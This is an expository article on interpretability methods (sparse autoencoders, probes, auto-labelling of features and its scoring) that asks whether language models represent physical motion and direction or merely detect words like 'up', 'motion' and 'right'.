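# Whether language models represent spatial motion and direction beyond direction words

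## Direction words, motion and internal features

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of a text. The network turns each piece into a long list of numbers, and interpretability researchers try to work out what those numbers represent. They have found patterns that seem to concern movement, orientation and place. Some respond when a text describes a person moving, and others let researchers track where a traveller is in a story. It is hard to tell what these patterns represent, because English uses the same few words for space and for much else. A pattern that responds to "up" may reflect upward movement or only the word.

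Direction words and physical motion can occur together or separately. The baseline sentence "She walked up the stairs" has both. "She climbed the ladder" describes upward motion without a direction word. "Prices went up" has the direction word but no physical motion. "He gave up" is an idiom in which "up" no longer indicates direction. "'Up' has two letters" mentions the word without using it.

A model might contain a word detector, which responds to "up" regardless of its meaning in the sentence. This is the simplest kind of lexical feature, one that responds to particular words or short phrases whatever they mean. The model might contain a sense detector, which responds to "up" only where it means a physical direction. It might contain a situation feature, which responds to upward motion however the text describes it and does not respond when the same words mean something else. Or it might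 contain a state variable, a quantity such as a climber's height, which the model updates as the text proceeds.

| Sentence | Word detector for "up" | Sense detector for "up" as a direction | Situation feature for upward motion | State variable for height |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She walked up the stairs | responds | responds | responds | rises |
| She climbed the ladder | quiet | quiet | responds | rises |
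| Prices went up | responds | quiet | quiet | unchanged |
| He gave up | responds | quiet | quiet | unchanged |
| "Up" has two letters | responds | quiet | quiet | unchanged |

The two right-hand columns agree in every row because distinguishing them requires a longer text, such as "She climbed four rungs, came down one, and stopped to answer the phone." A situation feature for upward motion should be active while she climbs and inactive afterward. A height variable should rise to four, drop to three, and stay at three during the phone call.

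Real features may not fit any of the columns. A feature for any kind of increase might respond to both the ladder and the prices. A feature for physical movement in general would match the upward-motion column in all five rows, so distinguishing it from a feature for upward motion requires another sentence, such as "she slid down the pole". The choice of verb also matters, because "climb" usually implies a direction, while "walk" needs another word to specify one.

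### Motion, location and heading

Motion is a change of location over time, and heading is the direction a traveller faces. A traveller who turns on the spot changes heading but not location, while backing out of a room means moving in the direction opposite to one's heading.

Animal brains represent location and direction partly separately. According to *Cell type, sub-region, and layer-specific speed representation in the hippocampal–entorhinal circuit*, place cells and grid cells reflect an animal's current location, head-direction cells encode the direction of its head, and some researchers have suggested that other cells encode speed. *Spatial Navigation and the Central Complex* treats location and orientation as the two pieces of information needed for navigation, and treats location as independent of orientation. The systems still interact, since disrupting the head-direction network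 impairs the grid cells. The findings show that a system can represent one of these quantities separately from another, but they don't show how a language model works.

The distinction limits what an experiment on a language model can establish. A feature that responds to "she climbed" may not encode how high she is. Suppose a text describes a walk as "two steps north, one step east, one step north". The final location is the sum of the steps, three north and one east, regardless of which way the traveller faces. Recovering that location from the model's activations therefore doesn't show whether the model represents heading. If the text instead read "turn left, take two steps, turn right, take one", the location would depend on the traveller's heading at each step. Recovering it would show that the turns affected the activations, but not that the model represents heading as a separate quantity.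 Recovering heading wouldn't show that the model represents location either, since two left turns reverse a traveller's heading wherever the traveller stands.

### From text to features

A model receives text as tokens, each of them a word or a piece of a word. It looks up a list of numbers for every token and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention step, which brings in information from other tokens, and a small network known as an MLP, which transforms the result at each token separately. Both add their output to the running list instead of replacing it. Leaving out some rescaling, one layer computes

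h′ = h + attention(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

The running list is called the residual stream, and its value at one token and one layer is called an activation. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) studies two small models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, in which the list holds 512 and 1,024 numbers, respectively.

Apart from any code for its position, the token "up" starts with the same numbers in "prices went up" as in "he gave up". The model's layers create every later difference from the context, which attention supplies. In GPT-style models, attention reaches only earlier tokens. The verb is already available at "up" in "he gave up", but at the first word of "'up' has two letters", the only context is an opening quotation mark. A test of whether the model separates mention from use therefore has to look at a later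 token. Capital letters and preceding spaces can also change which token a model receives, so a careful comparison keeps them constant.

In most of this research, a feature is a direction in activation space that researchers take to represent one property of the text. The further an activation extends in that direction, the more strongly the feature responds. Confusingly, that strength is also called the feature's activation. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a long survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) treat the idea that concepts correspond to directions as a useful approximation with known counterexamples. A related hypothesis, superposition, holds that a model represents more features than its activations have dimensions by using directions that are nearly perpendicular. This would explain why single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, and why researchers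 look for directions instead.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that finds such directions without anyone specifying them in advance. Researchers run the language model over a large body of text, collect its activations at one layer, and train the SAE to rebuild each activation from a few parts. An encoder turns the activation h into a much longer list z, and a decoder turns z back into an approximation ĥ:

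z = ReLU(E h + b)

ĥ = D z + c

Here E and D are tables of learned weights, b and c are learned offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of z is the strength of one feature. The matching column of D is that feature's direction, so ĥ is a weighted sum of directions plus an offset. Training minimises the average of

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ zᵢ

The squared term measures the error in the rebuilt activation. The sum is the sparsity penalty. Each active feature adds to it, and a larger λ leaves fewer features active. Training typically holds every column of D at length one, because shrinking z while lengthening the columns would otherwise lower the penalty without making z sparser. The full set of features is the SAE's dictionary.

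The penalty also weakens features that are plainly present. Newer designs avoid this. JumpReLU SAEs learn a threshold for each feature and set anything below it to zero, while Top-k SAEs keep only the k strongest features at each token. Barez and colleagues note that Gemma Scope, a public collection of dictionaries for Google's Gemma 2 models, uses JumpReLU, and that Llama Scope, for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, uses Top-k.

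Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three dictionaries on the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, with roughly 1, 4 and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token. The activations rebuilt from these features accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the originals, so up to 35% was not captured.

After training, the features have numbers but no names. *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Hussein, Raval and colleagues, 2025) explains a common way to label them, which is to collect passages on which a feature is active and ask a language model what the passages have in common. For direction words, the resulting label is weak evidence of what the feature detects. If the passages are about people walking up stairs, the feature could be detecting the word "up", its directional sense or the act of climbing,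 and the label "upward movement" would fit all three.

Some features are word detectors. Cunningham and colleagues found features that were active only on apostrophes, and others that were active only on the token "the". Even these can depend on context, because the apostrophes in "we'll" and "don't" had separate features.

*Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2025) tests whether features distinguish word senses, using 1,112 pairs of sentences that share a word. In half of the pairs the word changes meaning, as when "space" refers to outer space in one sentence and the gap between someone's teeth in the other. The test checks whether the word's most active feature is the same in both sentences. In GPT-2 small, deeper layers separated different meanings more often, and attention outputs did so more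 often than other parts of the same layer, which fits attention's role in bringing in context. But a change in the top feature shows only that context has altered the activation. A sense detector for "up" would have to activate across the many sentences where the word means a direction and stay inactive in the rest.

Templeton and colleagues found something closer to a situation feature in computer code. It responded to a misspelled variable name, "rihgt", in a Python program, to similar bugs in two other programming languages, and to division by zero, where nothing is misspelled. It did not respond to typing errors in English prose, so it appears to represent a kind of code error rather than misspelling. Researchers can test a possible motion feature in the same way, by describing one climb in different words, or inserting "up" into text where nothing moves, and checking which change affects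 the feature.

Failure to find a feature is harder to interpret. Barez and colleagues describe absorption, in which a specific feature takes over part of a general one. For example, a feature for words starting with "s" may miss "short" because "short" has its own feature. A general feature for upward motion could miss "climbed" for the same reason. A feature may also split in larger dictionaries. A feature for "bank" may split usefully into features for investment banks and river banks, or less usefully into features that respond to the token "bank" in any context. Two SAEs that differ only in their random starting point often share fewer than half of their features.

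### Probes and interventions

With a probe, researchers choose the quantity first. They take activations for many texts in which they know the answer, and fit a simple model that predicts it, usually a linear one:

ŷ = W h + b

Probing studies report accuracy for categories and usually R² for numbers such as coordinates. R² is the share of variation that the probe predicts. A score of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than guessing the average, and a negative score is worse. Since a flexible probe can fit almost anything, a good study also trains one on random labels and reports how much better the real probe scores.

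A linear probe can score highly even if the activations encode only counts of direction words. In a walk with one step per direction word, the distance north is the number of times "north" occurs minus the number of times "south" does, so the probe could recover the location perfectly from the counts.

Houghton, Zhou and Pluth (2026), in *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases*, trained probes to tell "up" as a standalone preposition from other words in the same sentences, with 1,000 examples of each. They then tested the probes on phrases like "pick up". Scores were lower for more frequent phrases and for phrases where "up" was more predictable from the verb. In the last layer of OLMo-3 7B, an open language model, the score averaged about 8.3 on a log-odds scale. It fell by 2.7 for each standard deviation increase in predictability and by 1.0 for each standard deviation increase in frequency.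 The token "up" is identical in all these phrases, so the drop must come from context.

Houghton and colleagues trained a second probe that also counted the "up" inside words like "cup" and "puppy", to check whether the first probe was only picking up a difference in meaning. The frequency effect remained in all four text models, while predictability had no effect in one of the small models and the opposite effect in another. They conclude that models store common phrases partly as wholes. A feature may therefore respond less to "he gave up" than to "she walked up the stairs" without representing direction, so a weaker response to the idiom is not enough to show that it does.

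To find out what the model uses, researchers have to interfere with it. Ablation removes something and measures what the model can no longer do. For a single direction w, it subtracts the part of the activation that lies along w:

h̃ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w

If removing that direction changes the output, the model was probably using it, although imperfect removal can also damage other information. If the output stays the same, the model may have a second copy of the information elsewhere.

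Activation patching replaces an activation with one from a different input. A researcher could save an activation from "she climbed the ladder", insert it while the model processes "she descended the ladder", and check whether the model now places her at the top. If it does, the activation carries information the model uses to place her, but that information could be her height or just the identity of the verb.

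Steering adds a direction v, scaled by a strength α, to a model's internal activation h, so that h̃ = h + αv. When Templeton and colleagues forced a feature for transport infrastructure to five times its maximum strength, the model mentioned a bridge where it otherwise would not have. Such effects may not carry over to other texts or models, and they can arise through pathways the model does not normally use. Also, if steering with a supposed upward-motion feature makes a model write "up" more often, a feature that only detects the word "up" would explain the result just as well.

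These interventions are necessary because information that a probe can read need not affect the output. It may be left over from an earlier step and unused by later layers. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) compares the SAE features that a probe relies on with those that the model's output is sensitive to. Ablating features shared by the two groups flipped the output far more often than ablating the same number of features that mattered only to the probe. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) finds a mismatch in both directions in image models that count objects. In the final layer, probes could read the count from the parts of the image that showed the objects, but patching those parts no longer changed the answer. In the middle layers, patching them did change the answer, even though probes recovered little of the count there.

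## Features labelled as movement or direction in GPT-2, Gemma and Llama

Neuronpedia is a public website that hosts sparse autoencoder dictionaries for open language models. Each feature's page gives an automatic label, how often the feature is active, and the words it promotes. The five features below come from four models released between 2019 and 2024, and all have labels about movement or direction.

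| Feature | Automatic labels | Active on | Promoted words include |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, layer 0, no. 11743 | "words related to movement or physical motion"; "terms related to 'motion' in various contexts" | 0.021% of tokens | motion, motions, Motion, movement |
| GPT-2 small, layer 9, no. 3165 | "keywords related to physical movement or motion"; "references to movement in various contexts" | 0.078% | motions, movements, cursor, direction, sideways |
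| Gemma-2B-IT, layer 12, no. 265 | "specific directions or instructions related to movement and location" | 0.078% | RIGHT, right, getRight, rights |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 19, no. 5457 | "phrases related to spatial movement or direction" | 0.074% | resher, ianne, iti, ewise |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 31, no. 7253 | "references to vertical and horizontal orientations or arrangements in data"; "the word 'vertical' and related spatial orientation terms describing directional divisions or arrangements" | 0.352% | IntoConstraints, direction, 方向, orientation, axis |

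The third column is the share of sampled tokens on which the feature is above zero. For GPT-2 small, Neuronpedia's sample has 24,576 passages of 128 tokens each, or about 3.1 million tokens, so 0.078% is roughly 2,450 tokens.

The promoted words come from the feature's direction alone, without any text. If d is that direction, and uₜ is the vector the model uses to score token t as the next token, the feature's direct effect on t is

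d · uₜ

Neuronpedia lists the ten tokens with the highest values and the ten with the lowest. The calculation treats the feature as if it fed straight into the output, so it leaves out any effect the feature has through the remaining layers.

None of the five pages has example texts, so a reader can't compare the labels with the passages they were based on. Each page shows the message "No Known Activations" but also reports an activity above zero, which means the feature does sometimes respond.

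### How a language model writes a label

All eight labels in the table come from the same method. According to Neuronpedia's *oai_token-act-pair* page, the method is OpenAI's, and the site's developer, Johnny Lin, modified it. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) introduced it for single neurons. The labelling model receives the passages where the feature was strongest, as lists of tokens with the feature's strength on each.

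Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, built a similar system and illustrated it with a feature whose label begins "prepositions and verbs denoting directional movement or change" and extends to reversals of position, state or context. The passages that activated it included "want to quickly circle back", "were forced to retreat" and "a return of responsibility". Of these three, probably only the retreat involves physical movement. The label "words for going back, literal or not" would also fit all three passages, and it would describe a lexical feature.

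The choice of passages also affects the label. Paulo and colleagues found that labels based only on the strongest activations were concise and specific but described weaker activations less well, while labels based on the full range could be too broad to be informative. If only the strongest activations were used, a feature that responded most to "motion" and weakly to "climbed" could get a label that fits only "motion".

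The labelling model is also never given the promoted words. Lin (2025), in *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method*, gives this as a reason for replacing the method. In one example, the old method described a feature as a mix of locations, political words and code, while a newer method that also supplies the promoted words labelled it "cities".

### A control that can only detect tokens

GPT-2's layer-0 feature is a useful control because its inputs limit what it can detect. According to Neuronpedia, its dictionary reads "blocks.0.hook_resid_pre", which is the residual stream before the first layer. Bloom (2024), in *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*, released the dictionary, and confirmed in the discussion below the post that layer 0 "is just the embeddings". *Understanding positional features in layer 0 SAEs*, a research note on GPT-2 small's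 layer-0 dictionary, gives the details. The activation at this point is the sum of a vector t for the token and a vector p for its position in the text. The strength of feature i is then

zᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · t + eᵢ · p + bᵢ)

where eᵢ is the feature's row of encoder weights and bᵢ its offset. No other token enters the formula. If "motion" is the fifth token in both "The judge denied the motion" and "The dancer repeated the motion", the feature has exactly the same strength in both. It must be lexical.

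The research note found that only about 50 of some 24,000 features mainly track position. It also found that a feature for arrows such as "->" began to respond to the fragment "leep" as well past the first 128 tokens, the length of the longest text used to train the dictionary. This error still depends only on the token and its position, so it doesn't weaken the control.

The promoted words are consistent with a detector for "motion". Five forms of the word have the highest values, from 4.08 to 2.59, followed by "movement" at 1.30. GPT-2 uses the same vectors to represent input tokens and to score output tokens, so a layer-0 direction that matches the input vector for "motion" will also promote "motion". The list therefore identifies the token that the feature detects, but it is weak evidence of what GPT-2 would write next.

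Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) found this pattern across GPT-2 small's dictionaries in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* They looked for features dominated by one whole word and its variants. The gap between the strongest and second strongest activations had to be at least 30% of the strongest, and one word had to fill at least 60% of the top twenty places. The most promoted token matched the one that activated the feature in 89% of these single-token features, compared with 12% of the others.

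Yet GPT-3.5 Turbo described the layer-0 feature as "words related to movement or physical motion", almost the same phrase it produced for the layer-9 feature. GPT-4o mini came closer by naming the word "motion". Similarly, GPT-3.5 Turbo described another layer-0 feature on Neuronpedia as "strategic positioning or planning", while GPT-4o mini described it as instances of the word "positioning". The newer labeller is not always more accurate, though. For a third layer-0 feature, Neuronpedia has one label about positions or statements that people take and another about positive actions or outcomes, although nothing at layer 0 can distinguish positive outcomes from other outcomes.

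So a feature with no access to context can still have a label about physical movement. The nearly identical label at layer 9 doesn't show that the feature there does anything more.

### Movement in GPT-2's layer 9

Feature 3165 could represent more than the current word, because its dictionary reads the residual stream after nine of GPT-2 small's twelve layers, when attention has already brought in information from earlier tokens.

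Studies of the dictionaries these features come from give conflicting evidence about how many features are lexical. Cho and colleagues found 364 single-token features in GPT-2 small, with 91% in layer 0 and only about 30 across the other eleven layers. But their criteria are strict and would exclude a feature that responded equally to "motion", "movement" and "shift", even though that feature would still be lexical.

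*Tokenized SAEs* (Dooms and Wilhelm, 2025) applied a looser test to the layer-8 dictionary from Bloom's release. It ran GPT-2 on single tokens, each preceded only by the marker that begins a document, and 76% of the features activated on at least one token. A minority did not activate on any of 212,000 common sequences of up to six tokens, and these features appeared to have more interesting meanings. If layer 9 is similar, feature 3165 probably activates on some isolated word. That would show that the word is enough to activate it, though context could still affect the activation.

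The words that feature 3165 promotes could fit either a detector for "move" or a feature for movement described in any words. Neuronpedia lists "motions", "motion", "movements", "patterns", "brisk", "cursor", "direction" and "sideways", along with the fragments "peed" and "able". Some of these often follow a form of "move", as in "move sideways" or "move the cursor", so a detector for that word could promote them. The highest value is 0.90, and the most suppressed token, the fragment "ihil", has −0.81. At layer 0 the corresponding values are 4.08 and −0.69. Because the scores for feature 3165 are modest, its link to movement rests on the shared meaning of the promoted words.

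The most important difference between the two labels is whether they cover only physical movement. "Physical movement or motion" would exclude political movements and movements in prices, which "movement in various contexts" could include. Example texts would help decide which label fits better.

Two other layer-9 features have similar labels. Neuronpedia describes feature 7845 as "verbs describing physical movements or directions" and feature 295 as "verbs and phrases related to physical movement and actions involving body parts". Feature 295 also has a second label, which concerns the intention to observe or act and does not mention the body.

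Features often share labels, even when people write the labels. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, examined 722 features that researchers had labelled by hand in two models. The researchers used only 235 different labels, and 82.1% of the features shared a label with at least one other feature. The label "plural nouns" covered 101 features. A claim that GPT-2 uses "its movement feature" would therefore need to specify which feature.

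### "Right", "vertical" and a list of fragments

Gemma-2B-IT is a version of Google's Gemma 2B trained to follow instructions. The label of its feature 265 is about directions for movement and location, but every promoted token that Neuronpedia lists is a form or fragment of "right". The six spellings of the word score between 1.04 and 1.11, followed by the programming term "getRight" at 0.80 and "rights" at 0.74.

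The simplest explanation is that the feature detects "right" and its strongest examples happened to be route instructions. But it may predict "right", becoming active on "turn" or on "the second door on the". Lin notes that the old labelling method usually misses such features, because it is based mainly on the token where the feature is active and leaves out the next one. A feature that predicts "right" would depend on context, and might even distinguish the direction from the legal sense. The presence of "rights" doesn't rule that out, since tokens with similar spellings often have similar output vectors, and a feature that promotes one tends to promote the others.

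The Gemma-2-9B feature concerns orientation more than movement. Besides "direction", "orientation" and "axis", Neuronpedia lists the Chinese and Japanese word 方向 and the German "richtung", which both mean "direction". This suggests that the feature's effect on the output isn't limited to English. The list doesn't show what activates the feature, which could still be the English word "vertical".

Several of the other promoted tokens come from code for mobile apps. "MainAxisSize" is a layout setting in Google's Flutter toolkit, and "IntoConstraints" is the end of a property name in Apple's layout system. The phrase "arrangements in data" in the first label fits these tokens better than it fits a person climbing or turning. GPT-4o mini wrote that label, which suggests a feature for a kind of layout. Claude Haiku 4.5 used the same labelling method, but its label names the word "vertical" and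 is closer to describing a word detector. Even if this feature turned out to respond to more than particular words, it would be weak evidence that Gemma represents motion.

The words promoted by the Llama feature do not help to interpret it. Neuronpedia lists fragments such as "resher", "ianne", "aggi" and "ordion", with values between 0.14 and 0.16. The most suppressed tokens have values of about −0.15, so promotion and suppression are similarly weak. Any spatial hints among the fragments, such as the Turkish ending "esinde", which can mean "in" or "at", are probably a coincidence, since the list contains only ten fragments from a vocabulary of more than 100,000 tokens.

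The fragments don't prove that the label is wrong, though it may be. The dictionary reads the stream after 20 of Llama's 32 layers, and the remaining twelve may change the feature's effect in ways that d · uₜ can't capture. Lin describes a feature in another model whose strongest activations always came just before the token "8", though the words it promoted had nothing to do with that number. A situation feature might also affect later processing without favouring any particular next word.

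The dictionary's creators trained it with the Top-k method and then converted it to JumpReLU, which is why Neuronpedia lists it as JumpReLU. Cho and colleagues report that this conversion changes the pattern of activations so much that their usual test for single-token features finds almost none. When they instead compared each feature's direction with the model's token vectors, they found 2,872 candidates across the 32 layers, all of which responded to the expected token at least once. Llama therefore has lexical features that a test based on activations alone can miss.

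### How researchers score labels

Bills and colleagues scored a label by giving it to a language model, which then predicted the feature's strength at each token of a text. In this method, called simulation scoring, the score is the correlation between the predicted and actual strengths. Paulo and colleagues introduced alternatives that need less compute. In detection scoring, a language model gets whole passages and uses the label to predict which ones activate the feature. In fuzzing, it gets passages with certain tokens marked and predicts whether the marked tokens are the ones that activate the feature. Neuronpedia shows no score for any of the labels in the table.

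A good score would not show whether a feature is lexical. Suppose a feature responds only to the token "motion" and has the label "physical movement". A scoring model uses the label to classify 100 passages that activate the feature and 100 random passages that don't. It wrongly rejects ten passages in the first group that are about motions in court, and wrongly accepts five in the second that describe someone walking or falling. It still classifies 185 of 200 correctly, or 92.5%, because only those 15 passages contain the word without physical movement or physical movement without the word.

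McCann also notes that, under detection scoring, any two features with the same label and the same pattern of activity on the test passages must receive the same score, however differently they behave elsewhere. He proposes testing each label on passages that activate one feature but not a similar one. For movement, the test could compare a feature for the word "motion" with one for people in motion.

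*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* sets a stricter standard.

The 2023 paper tested the GPT-4 labels from Bills and colleagues by checking whether each neuron activates on all the texts that refer to its labelled concept and on no others. Error rates were high, even among the labels in which GPT-4 was most confident.

Scores also vary for reasons unrelated to the feature. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, rescored the same features in two models while changing one part of the procedure at a time. They measured consistency as

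ICC = between-feature variance / (between-feature variance + within-feature variance)

A value near 1 means that scores reflect consistent differences between features, and the team treats anything below 0.5 as poor. When only the random choice of example passages changed, the value for detection was 0.18 in one model and 0.07 in the other, and the value for simulation was slightly below zero. Rewording the labels affected the scores much less, with values above 0.8 for both methods. For both methods, the ten best-scoring features in one random draw overlapped with the ten best in another about as much as expected by chance, or less. One good score for a movement label would therefore be weak evidence for that label unless other passages gave a similar result.

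In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) checked by hand 200 random Neuronpedia features from a large dictionary for Gemma 3 27B. For 155 of them, the examples that activated the feature most strongly had no coherent pattern. The label was accurate for 23 of the other 45. These rates may not apply to the older dictionaries in the table, but another example in the paper closely resembles the problem with the movement labels. Neuronpedia labelled that feature "lasting, enduring, eternal states", but the token with the highest activation was consistently "forever".

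A more direct check is to use a lookup table to predict a feature's strength from the current token alone. Bills and colleagues used such tables as a baseline, and comparing neurons against token baselines helped them find some that depended on context, including neurons for similes. For GPT-2's layer-0 feature, a table with an entry for every token at every position would be exact. For feature 3165, any variation the table didn't predict would measure how much the surrounding text matters, although that text could matter for reasons unrelated to movement.

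## Testing whether a feature follows a word or a situation

A label such as "physical movement" is a hypothesis about what activates a feature. Researchers can test it by changing a text's words but not the situation it describes, or the reverse. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, did both for features that appear to represent reasoning.

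They studied reasoning, not motion, so their numbers do not apply to motion features. Written-out reasoning relies on stock phrases such as "let me think", and its features may depend on particular words more or less than motion features do. The procedure would work for either kind of feature.

### Candidate features

Ma and colleagues sampled 1,000 passages from each of three sources: maths problems with written-out solutions, general questions with written-out reasoning, and the Pile, a large collection of mostly web text that served as the comparison. They cut the passages to 64 tokens and recorded each feature's highest activation in each one. They then used Cohen's d to measure how far apart the reasoning and comparison texts were:

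d = (mean on reasoning text − mean on comparison text) / pooled standard deviation

The pooled standard deviation measures how much activations typically vary within a group, so d = 1 means the two averages differ by one typical spread. The team chose the 100 features with the highest d as candidates. They repeated this for 22 configurations, which combined six open models with different layers, reasoning datasets and ranking methods. In the 14 main configurations, the candidates had an average d between 0.68 and 1.04.

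A high d doesn't show that a feature represents reasoning, because a detector for "wait" would also score well if reasoning texts contain that word more often. A search for motion features would have the same problem. If researchers compared stories about climbers with articles about tax law, a detector for "up" could easily rank among the top candidates.

### Token injection

Token injection tests whether the tokens that most strongly activate a candidate feature are enough to activate it. Ma and colleagues ranked tokens by the feature's average activation on them, chose three from the top ten, and inserted them into web text. They put the tokens at the start of a passage, spread them through it, or replaced random words with them. They also inserted pairs and triples of tokens that often occur together, and tokens along with the context that usually precedes them. For each of eight strategies,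 they calculated d again between 500 passages with insertions and 500 without. They classified the feature by the largest of the eight values.

| d after injection | Class | Share of candidates in the 14 main configurations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 or more | token-driven | 23–66% |
| 0.5 to 0.8 | partially token-driven | 6–16% |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | weakly token-driven | 14–25% |
| below 0.2, or not statistically significant | context-dependent | 10–55% |

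Injected tokens raised the activation of 45% to 90% of candidates in these configurations, counting weak effects. Raising the cutoff from 0.2 to 0.5 lowers the range to between 29% and 75%. The other eight configurations widen the 45% to 90% range at both ends. In the older Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B, 43% to 56% of candidates responded to the tokens, and fewer than 10% responded strongly. When the team ranked candidates by other measures in Gemma 3 4B, 95% or 96% of candidates responded.

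Ma and colleagues describe these features as activated by the tokens, but many were already active to some extent. For one layer of Gemma 3 12B, they report an average raw strength of 417 on unmodified web text, 550 after injection and 558 on reasoning text, so injection almost closed the gap between web and reasoning text. The medians were 26, 69 and 144, which suggests that a few very strong features dominate the averages and that injection closed only about a third of the gap for a typical feature.

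Two design choices may also make features look more dependent on tokens than they are. First, keeping the best of eight strategies favours large effects. Second, the comparison passages had no insertions, so part of the effect could come from any out-of-place word. Adding a comparison with three irrelevant words inserted would show how large that part is.

For motion, the test would separate the simplest lexical features from the rest. GPT-2's layer-0 feature for "motion" would respond to that word in any passage. A feature that detects the directional sense of "up" would probably not respond to "up" inserted into a random sentence, because the word rarely indicates a direction there. So a feature that responds to a word only in some contexts is not a plain word detector, but it may still detect a sense of the word rather than a situation.

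### Counterexamples and paraphrases

A feature that doesn't respond to isolated words may still follow a phrase, a sentence pattern or a style of writing. Ma and colleagues used the language model Gemini 3 Pro to look for counterexamples for up to 20 context-dependent features in each configuration. Gemini was given the tokens most associated with the feature and some passages that strongly activated it, and proposed a description of the pattern. It then wrote passages that had the pattern but no reasoning, and paraphrases that expressed the reasoning in different words.

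A passage without reasoning counted as a counterexample if its activation was above 50% of the feature's strongest activation on the original reasoning passages, and a paraphrase counted if its activation was below 5% of that maximum. The search ran for up to ten rounds, with five new texts of each kind per round, and stopped once it had three valid counterexamples of each kind.

None of the 248 features from the main configurations passed, nor did any of the 117 from three more models. One feature in Gemma 3 4B was active where a text laid out a plan for answering a question. It was also active on the advice that "tourists first need to traverse the dense jungle path", and on similar advice for hikers crossing a mountain pass. It seems to detect a sentence pattern in which a purpose ("To reach the ruins") comes before an obligation ("first need to"). A labelling model given only the passages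 about tourists and hikers might well have called it a feature for travel directions.

The test is very hard to pass. The language model gets up to 50 attempts at each kind of counterexample, so a feature that is right nearly all the time can still fail. Some paraphrases are also debatable. In one original passage, a narrator worked out which operation to use on a child's stickers, while the paraphrase stated the solution impersonally. A feature for planning could reasonably not activate on the paraphrase. Motion should cause fewer such disputes, because readers can usually agree on whether someone in a passage has climbed a ladder.

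Ma and colleagues also limit their conclusion to single features chosen by their activations. A model might represent reasoning across many features, or a feature might respond partly to a phrase and partly to the reasoning. Likewise, several features could together represent a climb even if each failed the test.

### Why sparse dictionaries may favour words

Ma and colleagues offer a mathematical reason why a dictionary might contain features for words that accompany a behaviour and none for the behaviour itself. They model an activation on reasoning text as

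h = a v₁ + b g

Here v₁ is the direction of a stable cue, such as the word "wait", and a is its strength. The random vector g represents everything that varies from one piece of reasoning to another, and b sets its overall strength. The average squared length of g is 1, and g spreads evenly over k − 1 other directions, all perpendicular to each other and to v₁.

The model describes the most favourable case for the dictionary, in which it already has one feature for every direction. Only the strength of each feature's response remains to be chosen. The best strengths minimise the squared error plus a sparsity penalty with weight λ. The penalty reduces every strength by λ/2 and sets any strength smaller than λ/2 to zero.

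The cue loses little, because its whole strength lies in one direction. The varying part divides its strength among k − 1 directions and has a typical size of only b/√(k − 1) in each. The result therefore depends on the ratio of the cutoff to that size:

u = (λ/2) / (b/√(k − 1)) = λ√(k − 1) / (2b)

The theorem states that the dictionary keeps, on average, at most a fraction Ψ(u) of the varying part's squared length, where

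Ψ(u) = √(2/π) · exp(−u²/2) / u

The proof also contains an exact expression for the fraction, 2(1 + u²)(1 − Φ(u)) − 2uφ(u), where φ and Φ are the standard normal density and cumulative distribution. The values for λ/b = 0.5 are as follows.

| Varying directions, k − 1 | u | Upper bound Ψ(u) | Exact average fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1 | 48% | 15% |
| 64 | 2 | 5.4% | 1.2% |
| 256 | 4 | 0.007% | 0.0006% |

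If the cue is as strong as the whole varying part (a = b), the dictionary keeps three quarters of its strength, or 56% of its squared length, in every row. Ma and colleagues prove a similar result for Top-k dictionaries. The share of the varying part that the dictionary keeps shrinks towards zero as the number of varying directions grows, if the number of active features stays fixed.

A text can describe upward motion by saying that a climber scrambles onto a ledge, reaches the ninth floor or watches the houses shrink, and many such descriptions also use the word "up". If the model's activations for these descriptions have little in common except the effect of "up", a sparse dictionary will tend to include a feature for the word and lose most of the other information. The lack of a feature for upward motion would then be only weak evidence that the model doesn't represent it.

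The theorem compares one stable direction with many variable ones, and the argument depends on Ma and colleagues' assumption that the cue is the stable one. If the model instead had a single direction for "someone is rising", which it used whatever the wording, that direction would be as stable as the cue, and the same mathematics would predict that the dictionary keeps it. Ma and colleagues present the theorem as a motivation for their experiments, and it can't show which description fits a real model.

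Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, also blame the dictionaries, but their reason is that standard training treats every token as a separate example, although the meaning of a passage usually changes more slowly than its words. Their version reserves 20% of the features for slowly changing properties and trains them to have similar activations on neighbouring tokens and dissimilar activations on unrelated texts. In Pythia-160M, these features grouped tokens by the subject of an exam question, whereas the features of a standard alternative grouped them mostly by part of speech.

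Such a dictionary might reveal a motion feature that an ordinary one misses, but the reward for stability favors some motion features over others. In "She climbed four rungs, came down one, and stopped to answer the phone", a feature for stories about climbing could stay active throughout, but a feature for upward motion has to turn off partway through, which the training would discourage.

### How much context a feature uses

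Injection and paraphrase tests need carefully prepared texts. *Measuring Semantic Abstractness of SAE Features via Nonlocality* (Lin, Sondhi and Qi, 2026) proposes a measure that needs only passages in which the feature is active. The measure, feature nonlocality, describes how widely the influence on a feature is spread across the current token and those before it.

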